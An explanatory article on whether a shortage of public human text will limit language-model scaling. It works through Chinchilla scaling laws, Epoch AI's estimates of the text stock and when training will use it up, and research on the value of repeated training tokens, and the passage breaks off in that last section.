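# Will data limit the scaling of language models, and how much weight do lab leaders' claims deserve?

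## What it means for data to limit scaling

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that AI had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power keeps growing but training data does not, because "we have but one internet", according to the technology news site The Decoder. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, left in May 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

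Sutskever's claim was about pretraining, and judging it takes some background on how developers build language models. A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that average about 0.8 of an English word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 800 billion words. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, adjustable numbers whose count is the model's size. During training, software compares the model's prediction of the next token in a text with the actual token, then adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this across trillions of tokens of mostly public text. Post-training covers everything later, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the parameters are adjusted according to a score for each attempt.

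Loss is the usual measure of how well pretraining went. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next in text it had not seen, take the negative logarithm, and average over the text. Lower is better. (A loss of 1.69, a number that comes up again below, means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 18%.)

The cost side is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the run took. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out the adjustments costs about twice that. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, this comes to

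$$C \approx 6ND$$

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Loss falls along a smooth curve as models and datasets grow, so developers can fit a formula to many small, cheap runs and use it to forecast an expensive one. The best-known formula of this kind, or scaling law, comes from the AI company DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted

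$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

and published the values $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

$E$ is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because the preceding text rarely determines the next word. Scaling can't reduce it. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text. It shrinks toward zero as the model grows, at a rate that $\alpha$ sets. $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for learning from a limited amount of text, and it shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows, at a rate that $\beta$ sets. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, this data term assumes that every token is new to the model, so the formula can't account for text that the model reads twice.

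For a fixed compute budget, $C \approx 6ND$ means that a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 20 tokens per parameter, with parameters and tokens growing in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for the same increase, which would have made the supply of text last a good deal longer.

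DeepMind tested the new rule against its earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Putting those numbers into the published formula gives a model term of 0.05 and a data term of 0.25, so most of the avoidable loss came from too little text. The replacement, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute. Its model term is 0.08 and its data term is 0.16. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

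The 20-to-1 rule has held up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites one successful reproduction and another study that found the rule robust to sizable perturbations. But developers often deliberately train on more text than the rule prescribes, a practice called overtraining, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The same survey lists Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, at about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Meta trained it with roughly the compute used for Chinchilla but more than ten times the text. A developer that overtrains can therefore run short of text long before a compute-optimal calculation would suggest.

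How much does the data term amount to at today's scale? Take Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, and then 300 trillion, which is the estimate by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, of all the usable public human text there is:

$$\frac{410.7}{(1.5\times10^{13})^{0.28}} \approx 0.084 \qquad\qquad \frac{410.7}{(3\times10^{14})^{0.28}} \approx 0.036$$

Twenty times the text cuts the data term by a bit more than half, a gain of about 0.048 in loss.

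These figures extrapolate an old fit far beyond its data. The largest dataset behind the formula had 500 billion tokens, so 15 trillion is 30 times as large and 300 trillion is 600 times as large. The coefficients are also unreliable. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original runs and found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding in the published values had made the fit worse. DeepMind's fit implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the rule in DeepMind's own paper, while the refit gives about 20. With the refitted coefficients, the data term is only 0.032 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.011 at 300 trillion, and $E$, the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, rises to 1.82. The twentyfold increase in text then lowers the loss by 0.021 instead of 0.048.

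The formula can also fit poorly when models are overtrained. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) fitted it to extremely long training runs, and none of the resulting curves matched the results for 150-million-parameter models well. The exact values therefore deserve little trust. The general shape, in which each term shrinks ever more slowly toward zero, is more reliable, and the argument about data limits depends mostly on that shape.

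### What compute cannot buy without text

Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens and can get no more. It can still use more compute to train a larger model, which shrinks the model term, but the data term stays the same. The table compares this developer with one that can find new text and grows its model and dataset together, at 20 tokens per parameter. The table uses the coefficients Hoffmann and colleagues published, and each loss is the amount above $E$.

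| Training compute (FLOP) | Model size with text fixed at 15 trillion tokens | Loss above $E$ | Model size and text when both grow | Loss above $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.75 × 10²⁵ | 750 billion | 0.121 | 750 billion; 15 trillion tokens | 0.121 |
| 6.75 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 trillion | 0.101 | 2.4 trillion; 47 trillion tokens | 0.086 |
| 6.75 × 10²⁷ | 75 trillion | 0.092 | 7.5 trillion; 150 trillion tokens | 0.061 |
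| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.084 | Unlimited | 0 |

A hundred times the compute takes the developer with fixed text from 0.121 to 0.092, and no amount of compute takes it below 0.084. The developer with new text almost reaches 0.084 with ten times the compute and goes well below it with a hundred times. Data can limit scaling in the sense that extra compute still helps, but less and less, and some of the loss can be removed only by more text or some way of learning more from the same text.

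How soon data limits scaling depends heavily on which coefficients are right. With the published ones, making a model infinitely large while holding its training data at 15 trillion tokens helps about as much as a 12-fold increase in compute balanced between model size and data. With the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the equivalent increase is about 70-fold. Villalobos and colleagues did a similar analysis with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens and found that larger models could deliver the equivalent of up to two further orders of magnitude of balanced scaling before the gains level off. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but a model with ten times the parameters also needs roughly ten times the arithmetic to generate each token.

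### Three claims under one name

The "data wall" is the supposed point at which a lack of new human text stops or sharply slows the gains from scaling. People who argue about it tend to run together three claims:

- Developers have nearly used up public human text.
- Gains from pretraining are slowing.
- Progress in what AI systems can do will stop.

Whether text is nearly used up depends on how much exists, how much of it is good enough to train on, and how much the largest runs use. Whether gains from pretraining are slowing depends on how much loss falls for each increase in compute. Progress in capability refers to finished systems, and pretraining loss is only one of the factors that affect how capable they are.

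The developer with 15 trillion tokens shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. It has used all its text, and its gains from pretraining have slowed: its next tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.020, compared with 0.035 if it had new text. Yet the new model still predicts text better than the old one, even before any post-training.

Gains can also slow when text is plentiful. In the right-hand columns of the table, where there is ample text, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.035 and the next by only 0.025, because the formula has diminishing returns built in. The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini models and a co-author of the Chinchilla paper, said each improvement now takes exponentially more effort. The formula implies this whether or not text is scarce, so a slowdown in pretraining does not by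 itself show that text has run out.

Villalobos and colleagues, who did more than most to popularize the worry about running out of text, wrote that training on all public human text "would not necessarily lead to a complete halt" to progress in model capabilities. They reasoned that models could still be made larger, and they expected new techniques: synthetic data (text that models write), learning from images and other media, and better use of each token. They thought progress beyond 2030 would need such innovations, and they expected them mainly because companies would spend far more on the problem once data became scarce relative to compute. That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that any particular technique works at scale.

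A more recent case comes from the AI100 study, for which Stanford University convenes an expert panel every five years. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that the panel found that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the largest models costs too much. The panel predicted that the next phase would rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. A headline about scaling "running out of road" fits the finding on data, but a reader could easily take it for a prediction that AI will stall, which the panel did not make. Sutskever's talk similarly moved from "peak data" to possible ways forward, including AI agents, synthetic data and more computation when models answer.

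### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Outsiders could settle much of this if companies published the size of their largest models, the number of tokens they were trained on and how many of those tokens were unique, but frontier companies mostly don't. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found them most opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models and the effects of that use. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, though some of that fall may be because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, a category that includes its size, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The 15-trillion-token figure for Llama 3 is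 public, but according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for its successor, Llama 4.

Even comparatively open work is hard for outsiders to check. To test the Chinchilla formula, Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover the losses from a chart in the paper by matching the colour of each dot to the scale at the side. They found an error, which the original authors confirmed, but the check was possible only because DeepMind had published the chart. Developers of current frontier models often publish no such chart.

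The people best placed to know whether data is limiting scaling are lab leaders, meaning the executives, chief scientists and heads of training at the companies that build frontier models. When they speak about it, they may be stating a technical belief, for instance that no large new source of text exists. They may be reporting what their company is doing, such as how much text its latest run used or whether the last increase in scale produced worthwhile gains. Or they may be forecasting what will happen to pretraining or to AI as a whole.

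"Peak data" can be read in all three ways. If it is a belief about the stock of text, anyone who can estimate the size of the web can form one, and Sutskever's years at OpenAI gave him only a modest advantage. If he meant that leading companies had already trained on nearly everything worth using, he was reporting something outsiders could not see, and his position counts for much more, though he had left OpenAI seven months earlier. The forecast is the weakest evidence of the three. In the transcript in the blog post *Pre training Is Dead*, he says that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end" but gives no date, so a change of method in almost any year could count as fulfilling the forecast. A few sentences later he says he will "speculate about what comes next", which is a much weaker commitment.

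## Estimating when training will use all public human text

One reading of "peak data" is that little unused text remains, which outsiders can check. The best-known attempt is by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They estimated how much usable public text exists, projected how much the largest training runs will use, and estimated the year in which a run would use all of it.

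### Counting the web

Nobody publishes the size of the web, so Villalobos and colleagues started by estimating the size of Google's index. Google reports a number of results for any search word. If a word appears in a known share of web pages, dividing the number of results by that share gives an estimate of the whole index. They did this for 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimate is rough, and Google's ordinary search page shows about half as many results for the same words as the programming interface they used.

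An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about 4 bytes, so

$$\frac{2.5\times10^{11}\ \text{pages}\times 7{,}000\ \text{bytes}}{4\ \text{bytes per token}} \approx 4.4\times10^{14}\ \text{tokens}$$

or 440 trillion. Their own simulation, which draws each input from a range instead of using one value, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

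They also made a lower and a higher estimate. The lower one, about 130 trillion tokens, is for Common Crawl, a free archive from which most open training datasets start. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a similar figure, over 100 trillion tokens, for an archive of more than 300 billion pages. If those pages were all different, they would hold over 500 trillion tokens at 7,000 bytes each, but the archive has many copies of the same pages, and Villalobos and colleagues put the number of unique addresses at 75 billion. For the higher estimate, they estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Adding up past years in proportion to the number of users gives 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including the parts that search engines can't reach.

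The stock of public human text grows slowly. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because pages disappear nearly as fast as people add them. The projection allows for growth of 0 to 10% a year.

### From raw text to 300 trillion

Most web text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting the model much. They relied partly on an experiment in which the best model came from keeping only a tenth of the raw crawl. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024, notes that the makers of FineWeb, a filtered web dataset, discarded about 85% of the tokens they began with. The roughly 15% they kept falls in the lower half of Villalobos and colleagues' range.

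Villalobos and colleagues then scaled the total back up, because a model can train on the same text more than once and keep improving for a while. Experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had suggested that repetition could make a dataset as useful as one at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take a wastefully large number of passes through the data.

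Taking the (geometric) middle of each range gives

$$510\ \text{trillion}\times 0.2\times 3.9 \approx 400\ \text{trillion}$$

which is close to the published result of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

The two adjustments nearly cancel, so the 300 trillion figure is easy to mistake for the amount of distinct text. It counts good text 3 to 5 times, so only about 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text are good enough to train on. A developer's token count should be compared with 300 trillion if it includes every pass over the data, and with 60 to 100 trillion if it covers only distinct text.

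### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the demand for training data with two equally weighted methods. In one, they fitted a trend to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, which had grown 2.4-fold a year. The largest datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, so four more years of this growth gives $10 \times 2.4^4 \approx 330$ trillion tokens in 2028.

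The other method starts from compute. Combining $C \approx 6ND$ with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

and they put into this a forecast of the largest training budget in each year. The two projections stay close until around 2030, when the compute-based one slows down because spending on compute can't keep growing so fast. The mixture crosses the stock of text in 2028 at the median, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

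They expected the crossing run to take about $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP, which is easy to check. With $D = 20N$, compute is $120N^2$, so

$$N=\sqrt{\frac{5\times10^{28}}{120}}\approx 2\times10^{13}\qquad\qquad D=20N\approx 4\times10^{14}$$

That is a model with 20 trillion parameters trained on 400 trillion tokens, the same order of magnitude as the stock. Epoch AI reached a similar estimate with a shorter calculation. The indexed web has about 30 times as much text as the largest known datasets of 2024, which had 15 trillion tokens. Training a model with 30 times the parameters on 30 times the text takes 900 times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that increase takes about five years, or until 2029. The two estimates aren't independent, though, because they use the same count of the web's text.

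The interval for the stock spans a factor of ten, but the dates span only a few years because when demand grows 2.4-fold a year, ten times as much text lasts only 2.6 years longer. The growth rate matters about as much. Across its 95% interval (roughly 1.9-fold to 3-fold a year), the time to get from 10 to 300 trillion tokens falls from about five and a half years to three. These dates assume that developers keep wanting more text at something like the old rate, and if they stop, demand may never reach the stock.

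### Overtraining and undertraining

The 2028 date assumes compute-optimal training, but many developers don't train this way. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. For the same compute, this takes $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$ times as much text, about one year's growth in demand. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text. The years below come from Villalobos and colleagues, and the other figures are calculated from $C \approx 6ND$ and a stock of 300 trillion tokens.

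| Tokens per parameter | Model size (parameters) | Training compute (FLOP) | Year the stock is fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 2028 |
| 100 (5x overtrained) | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 2027 |
| 2,000 (100x overtrained) | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2025 |

(The top row comes out lower than $5\times10^{28}$ because it uses 300 trillion tokens instead of 400 trillion.)

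Villalobos and colleagues built a small economic model to test whether a developer would overtrain a frontier model by a factor of 100. In it, a developer splits a fixed compute budget between training a language model and running it for customers, who buy more tokens when the model is better or cheaper. If demand responds only weakly to price, the most profitable choice is close to 20 tokens per parameter. If it responds strongly to both price and quality, 100x overtraining can be profitable. But they assumed various strengths of response instead of measuring them, and they left out the cost of gathering text. They also point out that heavy overtraining has mostly been for small models. Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by nearly 100x but the 70-billion-parameter version by only about 10x. The 2025 date therefore looks more like an extreme case than a forecast, and a developer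 that ran short of text could overtrain less.

A developer could also undertrain, which means training a larger model on the text it has. This can gain at most the equivalent of about two orders of magnitude of balanced scaling, and gaining that much takes two to three orders of magnitude more compute. The refitted Chinchilla coefficients imply diminishing returns. For a model with 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens, using ten times the compute on the same text helps as much as 7 times the compute would if text were plentiful. A hundred times the compute helps as much as 25 times would, and a thousand times helps as much as 46 times would. The ceiling is about 80 times. The first tenfold increase is therefore still a reasonable use of compute, but the third is a terrible one. Villalobos and colleagues think undertraining could sustain progress, at a falling rate, for another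 three to six years.

### The forecast that 2028 replaced

The 2022 edition of the same paper forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The researchers assumed that about half of high-quality text was filtered web pages and half was curated material such as books and scientific papers, which led them to estimate a total of about 10 trillion tokens.

Two later findings account for nearly all of the estimate's move from 2024 to 2028. Carefully filtered web text turned out to train models better than curated collections, and there is far more of it, so Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Muennighoff's experiments on repeating training data added another factor of 2 to 5. Together, these changes make the effective supply of text 10 to 25 times as large, enough to last about two and a half to four years longer if demand grows 2.4-fold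 a year.

So the old date failed because researchers learned to use text they had written off, not because anyone had miscounted the web. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the old estimate of all high-quality text. The 2028 date also depends on a judgement about which text is usable. It assumes the filtering and repetition methods of about 2023, and better methods would make the date later again. One revision doesn't show that such forecasts are always too early, but it's a good reason to treat the interval of 2026 to 2032 as too narrow.

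Epoch AI has not changed its estimate much since. Its September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, gives a stock of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, which frontier runs could use up before 2030 on current trends. The report puts recent dataset growth at 2.7-fold a year, but expects growth in the human text used for training to slow because companies are moving compute toward training for reasoning, which needs much less of it. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, which says the views are its authors' own. None of the entries from April 2026 onward on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page revises the stock estimate. Press accounts still repeat the old estimate without its date. In *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, published in August, Stan (2026) wrote that Epoch AI thinks good public text could run out within six years. Counting from 2026, that is 2032, the last year of an interval published in 2024.

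### What recent models used

The projection can now be compared with models whose developers publish token counts. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. These counts include any repeated text, so the amount of distinct text may be smaller. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would give 58 trillion in 2026, and DeepSeek used a bit more than half of that. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the trend is for the largest datasets anywhere and the leading companies with closed models mostly don't publish the sizes of theirs.

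Other reports from 2026 show how much can hide in a single number:

- The South Korean company Upstage used 19.7 trillion tokens for its Solar Open model, according to *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). It generated 4.5 trillion tokens with other models, so if each of these counts once, at most 15.2 trillion came from people.
- SK Telecom's count of 8.2 trillion, in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), also mixes web text, code and books with synthetic text.
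- In *Motif 3* (2026), the count is 12.5 trillion tokens, but the developers' tokenizer can merge several words into one token. With any of the other tokenizers they tried, the same text comes to more than 15 trillion.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports its training data better, listing the raw tokens, number of epochs and resulting total for each source. The per-source figures are still approximate because they come from dataset descriptions that may use different tokenizers. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, counts unique data points, so a processed-token count from a technical report belongs on the same chart only if the developer made a single pass over the data.

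DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 11% of the 300 trillion. If they were all distinct, however, they would be a third to a half of the 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct good text. They would also be about as much as Common Crawl can supply, which is 13 to 52 trillion tokens (10 to 40% of 130 trillion). A developer at this scale that wants more distinct text probably has to crawl the web itself, buy text, or lower its standards.

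DeepSeek got there with a fairly small compute budget. The larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, so its pretraining took roughly

$$6\times(4.9\times10^{10})\times(3.3\times10^{13})\approx 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about one five-thousandth of the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expected text to run out, for about a tenth of the text. DeepSeek used around 670 tokens for each parameter in use, more than 30 times the Chinchilla ratio. (The ratio comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so it is only a loose guide here.)

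If DeepSeek kept this ratio while its compute grew 4- to 5-fold a year, the pace Epoch AI reports for leading models, it would reach 300 trillion tokens in around three years, in 2029, with about 80 times more compute. If all its text so far is distinct, it would need to start repeating text in a year or two. This extrapolates from one company, but the date falls within the original interval even though DeepSeek's compute is far below what the compute-optimal projection requires. These counts don't support the 100x scenario, in which a training run would have used the whole stock by 2025. A closed company could have done so without disclosing it, but it would have needed about nine times as many tokens as DeepSeek used.

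### What the count leaves out

The count leaves out private text, such as social media posts behind a login, private messages and emails. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms hold about 760 trillion tokens and instant messages over a quadrillion. Some of their arithmetic is wrong. They give 75 billion tokens a year for Reddit posts and comments, but their figures multiply to about 5 billion. They also convert 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, when their own ratio gives about 7. These errors have opposite effects and hardly change the date, because even adding all closed-platform and message text would delay it by only about a year and a half.

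Access is the larger problem. Several companies hold this text, much of it is trivial, and training on people's messages would violate their privacy. In *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to use private data, disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI companies have exhausted all human data. The objection is fair, since a great deal of human text has never been used for training, but a general developer can't use most of it. Several social-media firms do train on material from their own platforms, according to a December 2024 feature in Nature, so the limit may come later for a company like Meta than for one with no platform.

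Whether video and audio would help depends on how many text tokens they are worth, which nobody has settled. Epoch AI estimated that there are 10 trillion seconds of video and about as many images online, and valued each second or image at 22 text tokens, which adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. One model uses 1,024 tokens for a single image, and at that rate the addition would be almost 50 times as large. A year later, Epoch AI thought that such data might increase the public stock tenfold or more. None of these figures shows that a language model learns as much from a token of video as from a token of text.

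Speech is easier to estimate in tokens because software can transcribe it. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, or about 2 to 3 tokens a second. If someone were talking throughout all 10 trillion seconds, the transcripts would come to 20 to 35 trillion tokens. That would add about as much text as the DeepSeek-V4 dataset contains, before removing silence, music and repeats.

**Books and PDFs.** The count uses the plain text of ordinary web pages, so it misses most of the text in scanned books and documents. Upstage extracted 0.4 trillion tokens from PDFs, about 2% of its total, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report*. Books in one well-known collection average about 590,000 characters, or 140,000 tokens, according to Villalobos and colleagues, so a trillion tokens would require about seven million books of that length. Scanning books is a sensible way to get better text, but it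 adds little to the total.

**Blocked sites and licences.** The estimate includes text that its owners don't want companies to use. Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues studied the best and most-used web sources in three training datasets. Nature reported that the share of tokens in those sources that site owners restrict from crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. If a third of all public text became unavailable, training would use up the rest only about six months earlier than estimated. Data quality could suffer more, because the restrictions fall on the best sources. But blocking crawlers doesn't affect copies that companies already have.

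Copyright covers much of the rest. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens, one-sixteenth of what DeepSeek used. More such text surely exists, but a developer limited to it would run short today rather than in 2028. *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that the Dutch model GEITje was taken down under legal pressure after complaints about its training text. Large companies can pay to license some copyrighted text, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI's agreements with Stack Overflow, *The Atlantic*, *TIME* and Vox Media. Epoch's researchers expected copyright to affect the quality of the available text more than the quantity.

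The amount of available text varies widely by language. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and English nearly half, according to figures Stan cites from the tracking firm W3Techs. If Chinese also made up 1.3% of distinct, good text, that would be only about a trillion tokens. The true amount is probably larger, but much Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat that don't share their data with outside developers, so those developers still face a shortage. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028.

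A shortage of text in one language need not hold back a model overall, since much of what a model learns from English text about mathematics, code or science carries over to other languages. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that its best model trails the leading closed models by three to six months in reasoning, a small gap given how little of the web is in Chinese. English text is a poorer substitute for material on local subjects, such as Korean law or medicine. Upstage had its staff select specialist Korean and English material by hand and raised the share of synthetic text to 64% in the later phases of training.

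## Valuing repeated text and training that needs less of it

Between two-thirds and four-fifths of the 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues counted as usable are repeats of the same text, so their forecast depends heavily on how much a repeated token is worth.

### What another pass is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 passes (epochs) over the same text. They kept the Chinchilla scaling law but replaced the number of training tokens with "effective data", the amount of new text that would have been equally useful:

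$$\hat D = U\left(1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right)$$

$U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^*$ is a constant that they fitted to 182 of their runs. The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. The fit gave $R^* = 15.39$, or about 6% less per pass, so early repeats are worth nearly as much as new text. After many passes, effective data levels off at $U(1+R^*)$.

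Four passes means $R = 3$, so

$$\frac{\hat D}{U} = 1 + 15.39\left(1 - e^{-3/15.39}\right) \approx 3.73$$

The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of passes. The last column shows the Chinchilla data term calculated from each result, using the coefficients Hoffmann and colleagues published, for the developer with a fixed 15 trillion tokens.

| Passes over the text | Worth this many passes over new text | Data term with 15 trillion distinct tokens |
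|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.058 |
| 8 | 6.62 | 0.049 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.043 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 0.038 |

If the formula holds, repetition lowers the minimum loss this developer can reach from 0.084 to 0.038 above $E$, which is as good as having about 246 trillion tokens of new text. The first four passes provide more than half of this reduction. Later passes improve the loss little for the compute they use, since going from 8 to 16 doubles the training compute but lowers the loss by only 0.006.

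The evidence for repeating text is strongest up to about four passes. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss on held-out text was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained for one pass over 178 billion distinct tokens. In a separate test on 19 language tasks, scores stayed about the same up to four passes and then started to drop. They could also replace up to half of the text with Python code without lowering those scores, and they suggested combining the two methods to get eight times as many training tokens. A developer that already trains on a lot of code already has part of that gain.

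The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition, so the factor of 3.73 for four passes should be applied to the 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens. Four passes over those are equivalent to 220 to 370 trillion tokens of new text. Multiplying 300 trillion by 3.73 would count repetition twice, which would give about 1,100 trillion tokens and push the 2028 date a year and a half later.

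### When repetition makes a model worse

Under the effective-data formula, another pass over the same text may not help, but it never makes the model worse. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their runs and left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit, reasoning that a developer can stop training before the loss rises. That is fair, but it means their formula can't be used to predict when to stop.

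Lovelace and colleagues set out to measure the harm. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens of filtered web text, for up to 16 passes. Their formula counts repeated tokens in full and adds a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form it is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

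The penalty grows with the number of repeats $R$ and with $N/U$, the number of parameters per distinct token, because a model with more parameters per token can memorise its text more easily. The only new constant is $P$, with a fitted value of 0.023. Across the runs with more than one pass, this formula explains 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with four fitted constants, in which each further pass adds a larger penalty than the last, explains 99%.

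Lovelace and colleagues then tested the formula by training the models it and the Chinchilla law recommend for 500 million distinct tokens and a budget of $2\times10^{19}$ FLOP. The four-constant version gives an optimum of 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The Chinchilla law, which treats every repeat as new text, gives 700 million parameters and 10 passes. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 20.4. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so these are losses of 2.88 and 3.02.) The 2023 formula's optimum, 950 million parameters and 7 passes, gave a perplexity of 19.3.

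The simplest version predicts nearly equal losses for the two configurations, 2.98 for the larger model and 2.97 for the smaller one, so using it would not have revealed the better model. The four-constant version predicts 2.91 and 3.05. The advice to train a much larger model for fewer passes therefore depends on the damage accelerating.

At half the compute, following the Chinchilla law had meant training a model with 390 million parameters for 8 passes over the data, which gave a perplexity of 18.95. Doubling the compute and following the same law made the model worse. With the new formula, doubling the compute made the model better at predicting text, lowering its perplexity from 18.5 to 17.7, but its average result on a set of 19 language tasks got slightly worse.

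In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to spend extra compute mainly on more passes through the data with a smaller model. Their formula discounts extra parameters in the same way as extra passes, and the constant they fitted for parameters was only 5.3, so a model that outgrows its dataset gains little from growing further. Lovelace and colleagues traced this to the Chinchilla part of the formula, whose coefficients the earlier team had fitted to DeepMind's runs instead of their own. Those coefficients explain only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-pass runs, while coefficients fitted to these runs explain 99%. The discount on extra parameters had mostly compensated for the poor fit. With the better coefficients, its constant rises from 5.3 to about 3,300, so the discount practically disappears, and the older formula also favours larger models and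 fewer passes.

One result still supports the older advice. Muennighoff and colleagues trained two models on 25 billion distinct tokens, using $9.3\times10^{21}$ FLOP, nearly 500 times the compute of the test above. The model with 27% fewer parameters and more passes had the lower loss. This is a single pair of runs, but it is the largest test of the question in either paper. The better model had about four distinct tokens per parameter, while the 2.2-billion-parameter model had less than a quarter of a token per parameter, so overfitting was a much smaller risk for the better model. Which advice is better probably depends on how scarce text is relative to model size.

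### Model size and duplicates

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. For models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, they first trained on different amounts of new text for a single pass, which gave a curve of loss against the amount of text. For each run with repetition, they could then read off $U_{eq}$, the amount of new text that would have given the same loss. With $D$ tokens processed in total, the value of a repeated token is

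$$\eta = \frac{U_{eq} - U}{D - U}$$

Suppose four passes over 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 3.4 billion. The 3 billion repeated tokens then reduced the loss as much as 2.4 billion new ones would have, so $\eta = 2.4/3 = 0.8$.

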